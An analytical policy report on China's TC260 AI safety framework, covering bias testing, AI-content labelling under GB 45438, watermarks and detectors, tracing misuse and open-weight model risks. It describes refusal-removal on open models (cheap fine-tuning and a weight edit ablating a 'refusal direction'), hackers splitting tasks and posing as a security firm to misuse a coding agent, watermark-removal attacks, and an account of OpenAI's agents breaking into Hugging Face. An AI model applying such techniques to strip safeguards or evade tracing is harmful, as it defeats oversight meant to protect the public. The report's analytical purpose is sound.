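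SingProbe is clearly a "technological means" of the kind TC260 wants, and Ant also released a benchmark that tests whether a guardrail reacts too early or too late. By Ant's own figures, SingProbe beat the public tools chosen for comparison at detecting unsafe answers, but only roughly matched the reference tool on hallucination. Because TC260 doesn't require a detection rate, a company could install SingProbe and truthfully claim to comply with the clause even if the tool missed many false answers.

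### Discrimination

All eight traits that TC260 names in clause 4.2.4(a) of version 1.0, such as ethnicity, gender and age, also appear in GB/T 45654. The standard adds a ninth category for other kinds of discrimination, and its test needs at least 50 questions on each category. Of the four clauses, this one matches the standard most closely.

However, the test looks for answers that contain discriminatory content. Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications, and the model gives women slightly lower scores than equally qualified men. No single answer would look discriminatory, because none of them mentions gender. To find the bias, an auditor would submit the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's, and compare the scores over many pairs. This is easy to do with access to the service and doesn't require seeing the training data or the model's parameters.

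Researchers also measure stereotypes by asking questions without giving enough information to answer them. A test from New York University tells a model about two people who differ in one trait, such as age, and asks which of them did something discreditable. The right response is that nobody can tell. When the model picks someone anyway, the researchers count how often its choice follows the stereotype. Researchers at Tianjin University published a version for Chinese stereotypes in 2023.

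An acceptable level of bias is harder to define than an acceptable level of error, because reasonable measures of fairness can conflict. Suppose a bank's model assesses two groups of 1,000 borrowers, and 200 in the first group and 100 in the second will default. In both groups, the model flags 60% of those who will default, and half of the people it flags do default. By those two measures it treats the groups equally. But it wrongly flags 120 of the 800 borrowers who will repay in the first group, or 15%, and only 60 of the 900 in the second, or about 7%. Researchers proved in 2016 that no scoring system can avoid this kind of conflict unless its predictions are perfect or the groups default at the same rate.

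TC260 wants developers to "prevent discrimination" but doesn't choose among these measures of fairness, so a bank could report whichever one made its model look fairest. The right choice probably differs between lending, hiring and medicine, so sector standards could settle it better than the framework. Until such standards exist, an auditor may have no agreed basis for failing a model, even after measuring the difference between groups precisely.

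## Labelling AI-generated content

Chinese regulators have set a minimum height for the lettering of labels on AI-generated images, but the matching clause in version 1.0 of the framework is very short. In 4.1.3(a), TC260 asks developers "to clearly label outputs" without explaining how. In section 5.2, part of the governance chapter, it calls for standards on explicit labels, which people can perceive, and implicit labels, which machines read from a file's data. It also proposes digital certificates to trace AI services.

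In risk 3.2.1(b) of the same version, TC260 warns that without clear labels, people may not know whether they are dealing with AI or where content came from. It adds that realistic fakes may get past face and voice recognition. Labels can reduce the confusion, but they can't protect recognition systems, because a fraudster who uses a cloned voice to deceive a bank has no reason to label it.

Chinese law already required labelling when TC260 wrote the framework, so the labelling clause restated existing policy. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (Qian, Oxford China Policy Lab, 2026) traces the requirement to rules on deepfake audio and video that took effect in January 2020. Rules in force since January 2023 extended it to text, images and virtual scenes and introduced the two kinds of label. TC260 had also published a practice guide on labelling in August 2023, according to Mondaq's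 *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. The existing policy lacked detail. For example, the 2020 rules didn't define a "prominent" label.

In March 2025, six months after version 1.0 of the framework, the CAC and three other agencies issued detailed labelling requirements in the *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025). The accompanying technical rules are in GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Both took effect on 1 September 2025. Qian calls GB 45438 China's first mandatory national standard on AI.

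TC260 has since found more uses for labels. In version 2.0 it recommended deepfake detection tools for government announcements and court evidence, as Jiang reports. Labels that were still attached would help developers filter out the unscreened synthetic data that TC260 lists as a risk in version 3.0. Under risk 2.2.2(c) of that version, TC260 also warns that people may mistake a humanlike robot for a person, which a mark in a file would not help prevent.

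### The required labels

The visible labels differ by medium. For text, images, audio and video, GB 45438 has these rules:

| Content | Form of the label | Where it goes | Minimum size or length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Words stating that AI generated it, or a small "AI" corner mark | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Legible font and colour |
| Image | Words | An edge or corner | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side |
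| Audio | Spoken words, or a rhythm: short, long, short, short | Start, end or a suitable point in between | Normal speaking speed, or a clear rhythm |
| Video | Words | An edge or corner of the opening frames | Letters at least 5% of the shortest side, for at least 2 seconds |

A label that uses words must say that AI generated or synthesised the content. A chatbot can show its label as a permanent notice on the screen. On a picture 1,024 pixels square, the letters must be at least 52 pixels high. On a vertical phone video 1,080 pixels wide, they must be at least 54 pixels high, but the label can disappear after two seconds, so people who start watching partway through may miss it.

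The audio rhythm label is Morse code for "AI". In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026), Yu Yonghe, who heads the CAC's network management technology bureau, defends it as shorter and more distinctive than speech. It is shorter, but a listener unfamiliar with the code will hear only beeps, so a recording can be lawfully labelled without these listeners knowing that it is AI-generated.

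Providers must add a visible label only where their service might confuse the public. Qian notes that the rules don't define confusion. The exemption for other services looks narrow in practice, because the standard's list of typical cases includes chatbots, voice cloning, face swaps, image generators, music, and any other service that generates or significantly changes content.

### The hidden label

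Implicit labels go into a file's metadata, which also records details such as a photograph's date. Providers must add them whether or not the content could confuse anyone. GB 45438 specifies one metadata entry, marked "AIGC", with seven fields. *Label* holds the status of the content, *ContentProducer* the name or code of the generating service, and *ProduceID* that service's unique number for the item. *ContentPropagator* and *PropagateID* hold the equivalent details for the platform that distributes the item. Two reserved fields can hold security information.

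On 28 August 2025, TC260 adopted a guide on writing this metadata entry into image files, including JPEG, PNG, WebP and GIF, according to Digital Policy Alert. Text is harder to label this way because, although an exported document can carry metadata, a paragraph copied into a message can't.

The reserved fields matter because metadata is easy to forge. A politician's aide could add an "AI-generated" entry to a genuine photograph of a bribe, then cite the entry as evidence that the photograph is fake. Article 10 of the measures bans malicious fabrication of labels as well as their removal, but a platform reading the entry can't reliably tell that it is false. A signature made with the provider's secret key would solve this problem. GB 45438 leaves such protection optional, and its example of a protected entry contains a 40-character hash. If that is an ordinary hash, it wouldn't stop the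 aide, because anyone who knows the method can compute a new one.

A file may carry only one such entry, which names only the most recent distributor. Yu explains that recording every platform in the chain would make tracing easier but raise platforms' transmission, storage and processing costs. An investigator who finds a fake on its fifth platform can therefore identify the generator and that platform, but not the three or four accounts in between.

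### How platforms sort content

Article 6 of the measures gives platforms three grades of certainty, which match the three values of the *Label* field.

| What the platform finds | Value | What it tells viewers |
|---|---|---|
| A metadata label stating that the content is AI-made | 1 | It is AI-generated |
| No metadata label, but the user declares it | 2 | It may be AI-generated |
| Neither of these, but a visible label or other traces of AI | 3 | It is suspected of being AI-generated |

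The grades depend more on the kind of evidence than on its strength. A user's admission of having used AI leads only to a "may be", while an unsigned line of metadata counts as confirmation, even though anyone could have typed it.

The rules also leave unclear how hard a platform must look for traces. Qian writes that platforms must actively detect AI-made content. Yu, whose agency led the drafting, writes that the system does not require them to detect it, and that the rules combine users' declarations with platforms' own identification of traces as a low-cost alternative. Article 6 is consistent with both accounts because it specifies what a platform must do after detecting something, but not how much it must detect.

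### One image from generator to screenshot

When a user asks a Chinese image generator for a picture of a flooded street, the provider writes "AI生成" ("AI-generated") in a corner and puts an entry with value 1 in the metadata. Article 4 requires the visible label to appear in the downloaded file as well as on the provider's website.

She uploads the file to a social platform. The platform reads the entry, shows a notice beside the picture and adds its own name to the distributor fields. So far the system works, and it can show what the picture is, who generated it and where it appeared.

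When a second user takes a screenshot, his phone creates a new file without the original metadata. The words in the corner are still visible because they are part of the picture, but the platform's notice survives only if the screenshot includes it. When he posts the screenshot on another platform, that platform finds no metadata entry. If its software detects the words in the corner, it can mark the picture as suspected AI-generated content. If he has cropped them out, the platform can rely only on his declaration or its own detector.

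| Stage | Words on the picture | Metadata entry | Notice on the platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download from the generator | Present | Present | None yet |
| First upload | Present | Present, with the platform's name | "AI-generated" |
| Screenshot | Present if in the frame | Lost | Lost unless in the frame |
| Second upload, uncropped | Present | Absent at first | "Suspected", if the platform notices |
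| Second upload, cropped | Lost | Absent at first | None, unless he declares it or a detector catches it |

The picture is the same at every stage, but its official classification goes from confirmed AI-generated content to none. The second platform may also write a new entry with value 3, which would stay with the file as if the generator were unknown.

Article 9 allows a provider to leave the visible label off a picture at the user's request, if the service agreement explains the user's duties and the provider keeps logs for at least six months. The picture must still have a label in its metadata, but a screenshot of it would lose that label.

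### Watermarks, signed records and detectors

A digital watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the content itself. For an image, software slightly changes the pixels in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can pick up. Google's SynthID works this way, and the company said in May 2025 that the tool had marked more than 10 billion pieces of content.

Watermarks for text are statistical. In a method that University of Maryland researchers published in 2023, a secret key and the preceding token divide the model's vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the software nudges the model towards green. Someone with the key can later count the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green and the text has T tokens, of which G are green, the test score is

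$$z = \frac{G - T/2}{\sqrt{T}/2}$$

In 200 tokens of ordinary writing, about 100 should be green. If 140 are green, the z-score is about 5.7, and ordinary writing would reach that count less than once in 100 million texts. The method weakens quickly as texts get shorter. If 21 of 30 tokens are green, the share is still 70%, but ordinary writing would reach it about one time in fifty. Paraphrasing also weakens the method. If it lowers the count in the longer text to 110, ordinary writing would reach that count about one time in eleven, and no platform could fairly label a post on that evidence.

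SynthID's text watermark chooses tokens differently but also relies on a secret key and a statistical test. Google DeepMind tried it on nearly 20 million live responses from its Gemini chatbot and reported in 2024 that users rated watermarked and unmarked answers about equally. Loss of quality is therefore no longer a strong objection to watermarking.

Removal is a better one. In 2024, academic researchers used generative models to rebuild watermarked images with almost no visible change. This removed the most resilient watermark in their main comparison from 93–99% of images, while simpler attacks removed it from at most 3%. In a public competition the same year, the winning team removed about 96% of the marks with little damage to the pictures. The 2024 study didn't test SynthID, so its figure could be better. These results also come from deliberate attempts to remove a mark. A watermark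 would probably have worked against the second user in the example, who only wanted to share a picture of a flood.

Article 5 of the measures encourages watermarks and GB 45438 permits them, but neither requires them. According to Yu, this is because watermarks, though widely recognised as robust, are too complex for the many small and medium-sized platforms. This is a reasonable argument about the websites that would have to read the marks, but a weaker one about companies that train image generators, which could add a mark and offer small platforms a tool to check for it.

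Signed provenance records make the opposite trade-off, being hard to forge but easy to lose. Under C2PA, a technical standard from a coalition of technology and media companies, the generator or camera attaches a record of how it made the file, with a cryptographic signature that no longer verifies if someone alters the file or the record. The aide in the earlier example couldn't forge such a record without a trusted signing key. PYMNTS's *Tech’s Big Push to Make AI Content Traceable* describes Anthropic, Apple, Canon and Google as working on proof of origin at the moment of creation. But a C2PA record is normally metadata too, so a screenshot loses it. When the Washington Post uploaded a deepfake video with such a record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. Signing can also fail. Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates in September 2025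 after a photographer got a camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

Detectors look for traces that AI leaves in content, so they do not depend on the generator marking its output, but they are the least reliable of these tools. Qian cites research in which commercial detectors scored 91% on wholly AI-made images but 55% on real images that AI had partly altered. Other detectors' scores fell by up to 40 percentage points on images from unfamiliar models. In 2023 OpenAI withdrew its text detector, which had caught 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human writing.

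As with filters for training data, even small error rates produce many mistakes on a big platform. Rednote, a Chinese social network, receives over 9 million posts a day. Suppose a tenth of them are AI-made and unlabelled, and a detector catches 91% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Each day it would catch 819,000 AI-made posts and wrongly flag 162,000 human ones. If its catch rate fell to 55%, it would miss 405,000 AI-made posts, and about a quarter of the posts it flagged would be by people. Apart from the number of daily posts and the 91% and 55% scores, these figures are hypothetical. People do complain of being wrongly flagged, and Qian describes digital artists who livestream themselves drawing to prove that their work is their own.

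### The European and Californian rules

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act specifies what a mark must achieve. Providers of generative AI systems must mark outputs in a machine-readable form so that others can detect them as artificial, and the method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. A European provider therefore has a legal problem if a screenshot removes the mark, whereas a Chinese provider has complied once the correct entry is in the file.

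In the EU, the duty to visibly disclose AI content falls mostly on users of AI systems. According to Mondaq's *中国与欧盟AI内容标识规则差异* (2026), a legal comparison for Chinese companies expanding into Europe, users must disclose deepfakes, with lighter rules for art and satire. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The Chinese measures have no such exception for reviewed text.

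Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission had proposed giving providers of generators already on the market until February 2027 to mark their outputs, so the date for an older product depends on the final text of that summer's amendments. In June 2026 the Commission published a code of practice on marking and labelling. Digital Watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content* (2026) notes that the code is voluntary but the underlying duties are binding. A company that doesn't sign has to prove by other means that its measures are adequate.

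The drafters had help from expert studies commissioned by the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Slaughter and May (2026). Qian reports that the code introduces error rates, the risk of false positives and robustness to alteration as criteria, but sets no numerical thresholds for them. The Chinese standard has numerical requirements for lettering but none for robustness, so neither system yet specifies what proportion of marks must survive ordinary sharing.

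California's AI Transparency Act, whose first phase took effect in August 2026, has one useful feature that the Chinese measures lack. Large providers must embed information about the content's origin that is permanent or extremely hard to remove, and give the public a free tool to check for it. World Journal's *AI假圖、假聲更難藏 加州新法上路要求植入「數位身分證」* also cites policy experts who warn that someone called by a cloned voice claiming to be a relative in trouble is unlikely to stop and verify the audio.

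### Compliance and enforcement since September 2025

By the week the measures took effect, Tencent, Douyin, RedNote, Weibo and DeepSeek had announced how they would comply, according to the law firm Linklaters. Shanghai's internet regulator helped set up an alliance in which more than 30 companies tested whether they could read each other's hidden labels.

According to Yu, in the first four months generators such as Doubao and DeepSeek labelled more than 150 billion pieces of content and supplied over a billion labelled files, while the main social platforms added notices to more than 220 million items. These preliminary official figures show that labelling is under way, but not what share of AI-made content is labelled, because most chatbot answers never reach a social platform and nobody knows how many AI-made posts went up without a notice.

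Qian found many clearly AI-made videos without labels on WeChat and Rednote in early June 2026, after a new enforcement campaign had begun. A researcher from the newsletter ChinaTalk had found the same on Rednote in February. Two people's browsing can't show how common violations were, but they evidently weren't hard to find.

Some companies sell the exemption in Article 9 as a paid feature. ByteDance's image and video generator Dreamina puts visible labels on free users' output but not on paying subscribers' output. ByteDance's overseas service Seedance 2.0 adds no visible labels by default, and people in China can reach it through a VPN. Shops on the marketplace Taobao sell label removal, although Article 10 bans tools and services for malicious removal.

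The CAC has responded with campaigns, one of which removed 960,000 pieces of problematic content in two months, only some of it unlabelled AI material. Chinese internet users upload more than 130 million videos a day, so the campaign removed about one item for every 8,000 videos posted in that time. Rednote reported over a million cases of AI-related misconduct from January to April 2026, most of them accounts run by AI. Qian attributes Rednote's effort largely to its interest in keeping its community human, and expects platforms that earn money from sheer traffic to be more tolerant.

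Penalties for labelling violations seem to have followed in 2026. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026), a guide for foreign businesses, describes enforcement as intensifying, with labelling as a main driver. Mills (2026), in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026*, reports that the CAC sanctioned several apps over labelling, including the video editor Jianying and Jimeng AI (Dreamina's Chinese name). If so, the CAC sanctioned a service that sells unlabelled output. The report needs confirmation, though, because the same article presents the voluntary Framework 3.0 as mandatory.

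### Whether the label is there, and whether it helps

The four words in version 1.0 are not specific enough on their own. Combined with GB 45438, they are more specific than almost anything else in the framework, because the standard sets out the labels' wording, placement, size and data fields. The labels are also feasible, since adding words to an image or an entry to its metadata takes very little computing.

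An outsider can test the generator without special access by requesting 300 pictures, measuring the label's letters and reading the metadata. If all 300 are correct, the service very probably fails less than 1% of the time. An outsider can also test a platform by uploading labelled files and counting the notices. The same count is possible for files without metadata, but GB 45438 sets no minimum detection rate to compare it with. CFEII's *Labeling management capability requirements for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025), a voluntary industry standard, includes an example of a scoring method, but the method scores how well a company manages its labelling.

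It is much harder to show that labels leave people less deceived. The official evidence is a survey that TC260's secretariat ran a month after the measures took effect. In it, 76.4% of respondents said they had clearly noticed more labels, and 60% said the labels worked as a warning and helped them recognise AI content. But the standards body was asking about its own system, and people who feel better informed may still believe a fake.

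Experiments elsewhere give mixed results. In a 2024 study of nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain, labelling a headline as AI-generated made readers trust it less, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. In British experiments published in 2026, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many still relied on the confession despite a specific warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning.

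Partial labelling can also make unlabelled AI-generated content more credible. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 videos in a feed are AI-made and 70 of them carry labels. Only 30 of the 930 unlabelled videos, or about 3%, are AI-made, compared with 10% if nothing were labelled. Viewers would be right to trust unlabelled videos more, but the extra trust would also benefit the 30 AI-made ones, which will include most of those whose makers removed the label to deceive. Researchers found this effect with fact-checking labels in 2020, when warnings on some false headlines made the unmarked false ones seem more accurate.

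A platform could find out which effect is larger by showing AI notices to a random half of its users for a month and hiding them from the rest. It would then ask both groups whether certain events had really happened, including some depicted in unlabelled fakes. The CAC would have to permit the experiment, since hiding the notices would breach the measures.

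## Tracing use, and models released openly

A label on a picture can record which service made it, but not who asked for it or why. Version 1.0 of the framework also has clauses on identifying AI services, tracing how people use them and limiting what the services can do.

In section 5.2, in the governance chapter, TC260 calls for digital certificates to label AI systems that serve the public. On the web, a certificate authority checks who controls a site and signs a file linking the site's name to a cryptographic key. The visitor's browser then confirms that the site holds the key. A similar arrangement would let someone confirm that an app labeled DeepSeek belongs to DeepSeek. It wouldn't show which model the app was using, because the company could change the model and keep the certificate. Since April 2024, the CAC has used a cruder method, telling generative AI services to display the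 name and filing number of the registered model behind them. Certificates would be an improvement because anyone can copy a number onto a fake app.

In measure 4.2.2(b), TC260 calls for better tracing of the "end use" of AI systems, to keep them out of high-risk activities such as making weapons of mass destruction. Export controls also track end use. A Chinese company that exports a controlled chemical must have the buyer state what it will be used for and promise not to change that use without permission. Chatbot users make no such declaration, and one person may ask about a school essay, a rash and an industrial solvent in the same hour, so the provider has to infer the purpose from the conversations.

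Under measure 4.2.2(a), providers should set limits that suit the user's actual situation, remove features that could be abused, and offer nothing beyond the preset scope. The scope is easy to check for a service with one purpose. A bank's chatbot should discuss accounts, so an auditor could test it by asking for poems, code and chemistry. In 2023, visitors to a Chevrolet dealer's website in California got its chatbot to write computer code and to agree to sell a car for one dollar. A company can prevent most of this by checking the topic of each question before it reaches the model. Leaving out a tool is more reliable, because a chatbot without email access can't send email. The measure hardly limits a general assistant, though, because its preset scope covers nearly everything.

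How much of this a developer can do depends on where the model runs.

| Control in version 1.0 | Developer's own app | Another company's app, using the developer's servers | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preset scope, 4.2.2(a) | Developer sets it | Mostly the other company sets it | Whoever runs it sets it |
| Cutting a feature, 4.2.2(a) | At any time | At any time, for features on the developer's servers | Only before release |
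| Tracing end use, 4.2.2(b) | Accounts and full logs | Logs, but users known only to the other company | Nothing |
| Ending service after misuse, 6.2(i) | Close the account | Cut off the company, or one of its users | Legal action under the licence, if its terms allow |

### Tracing on a hosted service

A company that runs the model itself has to know who its users are, record what they ask, recognise misuse in those records, and keep them long enough for a pattern to show.

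Rules on synthetic content in force since January 2023 require Chinese providers to verify users' identities, for example through a phone number. American companies began verifying users later and do less. Since April 2025, OpenAI has asked business customers for a government identity document before they can use some of its most advanced models. For GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a US non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists real-time monitoring classifiers, enforcement against accounts, and "API safety identifiers". A customer company attaches one of these codes to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the whole company or learning that person's name.

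Determined users get around all of these measures. In June 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware author who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to his program, and then abandoned the account. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect its model's answers. Phone verification would make this more expensive, but people can buy verified accounts.

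How long a provider keeps its logs matters because a single question often looks innocent. Suppose someone asks five questions a month for a year, and together they add up to a weapons project. A provider that deletes its logs after 30 days can see only about five of the questions at once, while one that keeps them for six months can see about 30. OpenAI keeps most business customers' data for up to 30 days to check for abuse. Anthropic keeps conversations that its classifiers flag for up to two years, and the classifiers' scores for up to seven years. Chinese law requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months, but these can be logs of connections that leave out the conversations.

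Published cases show that tracing works at least some of the time. Between February 2024, when it began publishing such cases, and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that broke its rules. In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. They divided the attack into small tasks and told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, closed accounts as it identified them, and notified the organisations affected, but a few of the intrusions had already succeeded.

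These reports cover only the people the companies caught, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. They also deal mostly with hacking, fraud and propaganda, and rarely with the weapons-making that TC260 has in mind in 4.2.2(b). That could mean few people try it, or that the attempts are harder to recognise. A regulator could get better evidence by giving testers a script of harmless-looking requests that add up to a forbidden project, having them spread the requests over several accounts, and timing how long the provider takes to link the accounts.

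TC260's clause sets no such test, but American companies' policies are often no more precise. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. But the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI's main safety policy gave only illustrative examples of safeguards against malicious users, and that Anthropic's standard for its more dangerous models described high-level outcomes without measurable steps.

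### The privacy cost

Tracing end use means reading what people type and connecting it to who they are. In measure 4.2.3(b) of the same version, TC260 calls for strict measures against the abuse of AI systems that analyse users' queries to profile their "identity, preference, and personal mindset". A provider looking for a would-be poisoner does much the same analysis for a different reason. China's Interim Measures for generative AI also forbid providers from collecting unnecessary personal information or unlawfully keeping records that identify users. TC260 doesn't explain in version 1.0 how a provider should reconcile these duties with tracing.

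Litigants and governments also want access to these logs. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted, as possible evidence in newspapers' copyright case against it. The order lasted until that September. In China, providers that find someone using their service for illegal activity must keep records and report it to the authorities. Since Chinese law also bans some political speech, a system built to find people making nerve agents could also be used to find dissidents.

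Companies can avoid some of the privacy loss that comes with tracing use. In December 2024 Anthropic described a tool that has a model summarise conversations, groups similar summaries, and shows analysts only groups that contain enough different accounts. Anthropic used it to find networks of accounts producing spam. But to ban anyone, the company has to trace the group back to individual accounts.

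### After the download

A developer who publishes a model's parameters gives up nearly all of this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists measures that leading companies' policies share, including security to keep unauthorised people from getting the parameters and restrictions on access to dangerous capabilities. Developers of open models deliberately give up that security and can't enforce most of the restrictions. A licence can still forbid certain uses, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict use.

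Openly released models are no longer weak. On 16 July 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (The Wire China, 2026) reports that within a day it had displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched ranking for web-interface coding. The size of such models gives some protection. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.4 terabytes, so running it requires ten or more high-end AI chips. A criminal would probably have to rent them, and the rental company could check its customers even if it never saw their prompts. This gives the rental company, but not the developer, a way to control use, and it doesn't apply to the many smaller models that run on one machine.

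Whoever has the parameters can remove the refusals cheaply. In 2023, three researchers retrained Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200, after which it refused almost nothing. In 2024 another group showed that retraining wasn't even necessary. They recorded the internal activity of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests, and took the difference between the two averages. This gave a single direction, $\hat{r}$, in the model's internal space, which was strongly present when the model was about to refuse. They then edited each parameter matrix $W$ that writes into that space:

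$$W' = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{\top}W$$

After the edit, no layer can write along the refusal direction. The models stopped refusing most harmful requests and lost little of their general ability.

People are already misusing open tools and Chinese models. The ChinAI newsletter's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an account of a Chinese state institute's report, cites a hacking chatbot called KawaiiGPT that spread on GitHub and took under five minutes to install. Ding and Anderson, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, relay the security company CrowdStrike's October 2026 finding that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. They don't specify whether the hackers ran their own copy or used DeepSeek's service. If the hackers used the service, DeepSeek had logs and could have done what Anthropic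 did.

In version 2.0, TC260 warned that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Its only countermeasure is better assessment of the flaws that adapted models inherit from base models. Sheehan and Singer found this unsatisfying, and it does little to stop criminals. It is more useful to the honest majority, since a hospital or small company that adapts a base model has no other way to learn about its weaknesses. But TC260 doesn't settle who should do the assessment or what should happen if the result is bad.

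In version 3.0, TC260 puts the weaknesses of open and closed models in one entry, 2.1.1(b), and doesn't present openness as more dangerous. CCTV News reports that 3.0 promotes traceability, which could mean tracing users, content or models. It also reports that companies should build safety into every step of a product's life, including its withdrawal. A developer can switch off a hosted model but can't withdraw one that thousands of people have copied.

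### Safeguards meant to survive modification

If nobody can control a model after release, its safety has to be built into its parameters. One way to do this is to filter the training data. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the effect of filtering lasted through 300 million tokens of further training on harmful text.

Another way is to train the model against simulated attackers. The developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy on harmful material, as an attacker would, and adjusts the original so that the copy learns as little as possible. In 2024 a team reported that models trained this way withstood hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year other researchers found that the protection could fail after small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the attacker's training examples.

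A developer can also assume that a model's safeguards will fail and measure the resulting danger. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI deliberately fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. That version still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" danger level. Compared with other open models, it added at most a little biological capability. This kind of test is much closer to what an assessment clause should require than a search for inherited flaws, because it examines the model a criminal would make. But the estimate holds only until someone finds a better way to fine-tune the model, and a company that assesses its own release has an interest in the result.

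Chinese developers have begun reducing dangerous abilities in their models before release. Moonshot took cyber-related material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to preserve general coding skill, according to a Reuters report relayed by Mehr News. The company says it doesn't want to publish weights that advance the frontier of cyber capability. Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model, according to Ding and Anderson. These reductions may not last. A model that writes good software already has most of the skills needed to find flaws in it, so hacking ability is probably easier to restore than knowledge of a particular pathogen. Outsiders can test this by fine-tuning the released models on security exercises and measuring how quickly the ability returns.

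### Which model came from which

Assessing how flaws spread requires knowing which models descend from which. Clause 6.2(e) of version 1.0 addresses this on paper by calling on service providers to review developers' statements of responsibility, so that the chain can be traced back through any reused models. On Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, uploaders can name the base model in a description field, but the field relies on their honesty. In 2025 Alibaba counted more than 100,000 models derived from its Qwen series alone.

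Researchers can sometimes tell which model another was derived from by comparing their parameters. Fine-tuning usually changes each parameter only slightly, so a derived model stays close to its parent, while models trained from different random starting points have practically unrelated parameters. In 2024 researchers used these distances to reconstruct family trees of models. The comparison is harder when the models have different structures. In July 2025 an anonymous group claimed that Huawei had built its Pangu Pro model from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Because the two structures differed, the group compared how the spread of parameter values changed from layer to layer, and reported a correlation of 0.927. Huawei denied the claim. A similar pattern of this kind is weaker evidence than similar parameters.

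A model can inherit behaviour from another model without any trace of it in its parameters. In January 2025 DeepSeek published six small models, made by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama on answers written by its own R1 model. Their parameters can be traced to Alibaba or Meta, but much of their behaviour, and possibly some of their faults, came from DeepSeek.

Derived models can also be safer than the originals. Huawei and Zhejiang University retrained R1 to meet Chinese content rules, apparently without DeepSeek's involvement, and published the result. Jackson (2025), in *Huawei Unveils ‘Safe’ DeepSeek Model to Meet China’s AI Content Rules*, reports that it blocked nearly all of 14 common kinds of harmful request but only a little over 40% of attempts to get round its safeguards. Tests of the original model therefore don't establish how models derived from it will behave.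 This limit also applies to the tests covered in The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, in which the testers reached the model through DeepSeek's own interface.

Lineage records would help a developer warn companies that built on a flawed model, but they wouldn't help it find a criminal who runs a modified copy and never uploads it.

### Staged release and the case for openness

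Developers can also delay publishing a model's weights, a step they can't reverse. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months in 2019, and looked for misuse before releasing each larger one. The modern version is to offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights later. AI Safety in China (2026), a newsletter from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, describes the release of Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as staged. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026. That gave defenders time to repair those flaws, but the model could still find new ones afterwards.

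Alibaba went further and withheld the parameters of its latest flagship Qwen model. The government may be moving in the same direction. In October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. "World-leading" language models could also face restrictions on use abroad. In clause 4.1.2(f) of version 1.0, TC260 had already told developers to follow export controls when providing models abroad. An export ban would probably also effectively ban the open release of the models it covered, since a file on a public website is available in every country.

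A clampdown on open-weight models would be a notable change. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that observers have predicted one since January 2025 but that open releases have continued. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference in Shanghai to encourage open source. TC260 also encouraged it in section 5.5 of the framework's version 1.0, as a way to make China's supply of AI technology more secure.

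Chinese developers argue that security teams can inspect, modify and run an open model themselves. Their best example is the American company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial US models, but their restrictions got in the way, so it did the work with Z.AI's open GLM-5.2. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster, says the analysis took a few hours, and argues that open models can heal themselves because thousands of users find and repair faults without waiting for one supplier.

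The Hugging Face case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct defenders. But GLM-5.2 would also have read attack logs for an attacker, and a closed developer can help defenders by giving vetted ones fuller access, as Anthropic does with Mythos Preview. The self-healing argument is true of each user's own copy, while TC260's concern in 3.0 is that nobody can repair all the copies. Privacy is a stronger argument for openness. A hospital that runs a downloaded model sends its patients' records to no one, and the lack of logs that protects those records also makes end use untraceable. Cost also matters, and Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* finds that developers rank openness close to performance when choosing a model to build on.

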